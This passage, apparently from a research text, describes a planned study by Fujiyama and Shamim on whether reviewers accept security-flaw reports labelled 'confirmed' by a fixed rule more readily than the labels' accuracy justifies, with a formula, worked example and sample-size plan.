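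Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, have planned a related experiment but have not yet run it on anyone. Reviewers would see reports of security flaws, some presented as confirmed by a fixed rule and others as a language model's opinion. The researchers want to know whether the word "confirmed" earns more acceptance than it deserves:

excess acceptance = difference in acceptance − difference in accuracy.

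If reviewers accepted 90% of the confirmed reports and 70% of the model's, the gap in acceptance would be 20 percentage points. If 85% of the confirmed reports and 80% of the model's were correct, the gap in accuracy would be 5 points, leaving an excess of 15. The same formula would work for verdicts with and without a "reproducible" label. Fujiyama and Shamim calculate that 48 participants would give them a good chance of detecting a nine-point difference in acceptance. Their main difficulty is finding flaws that both the rule and the model have judged, which they need so that only the label differs. They set a minimum of eight such flaws and have found one.
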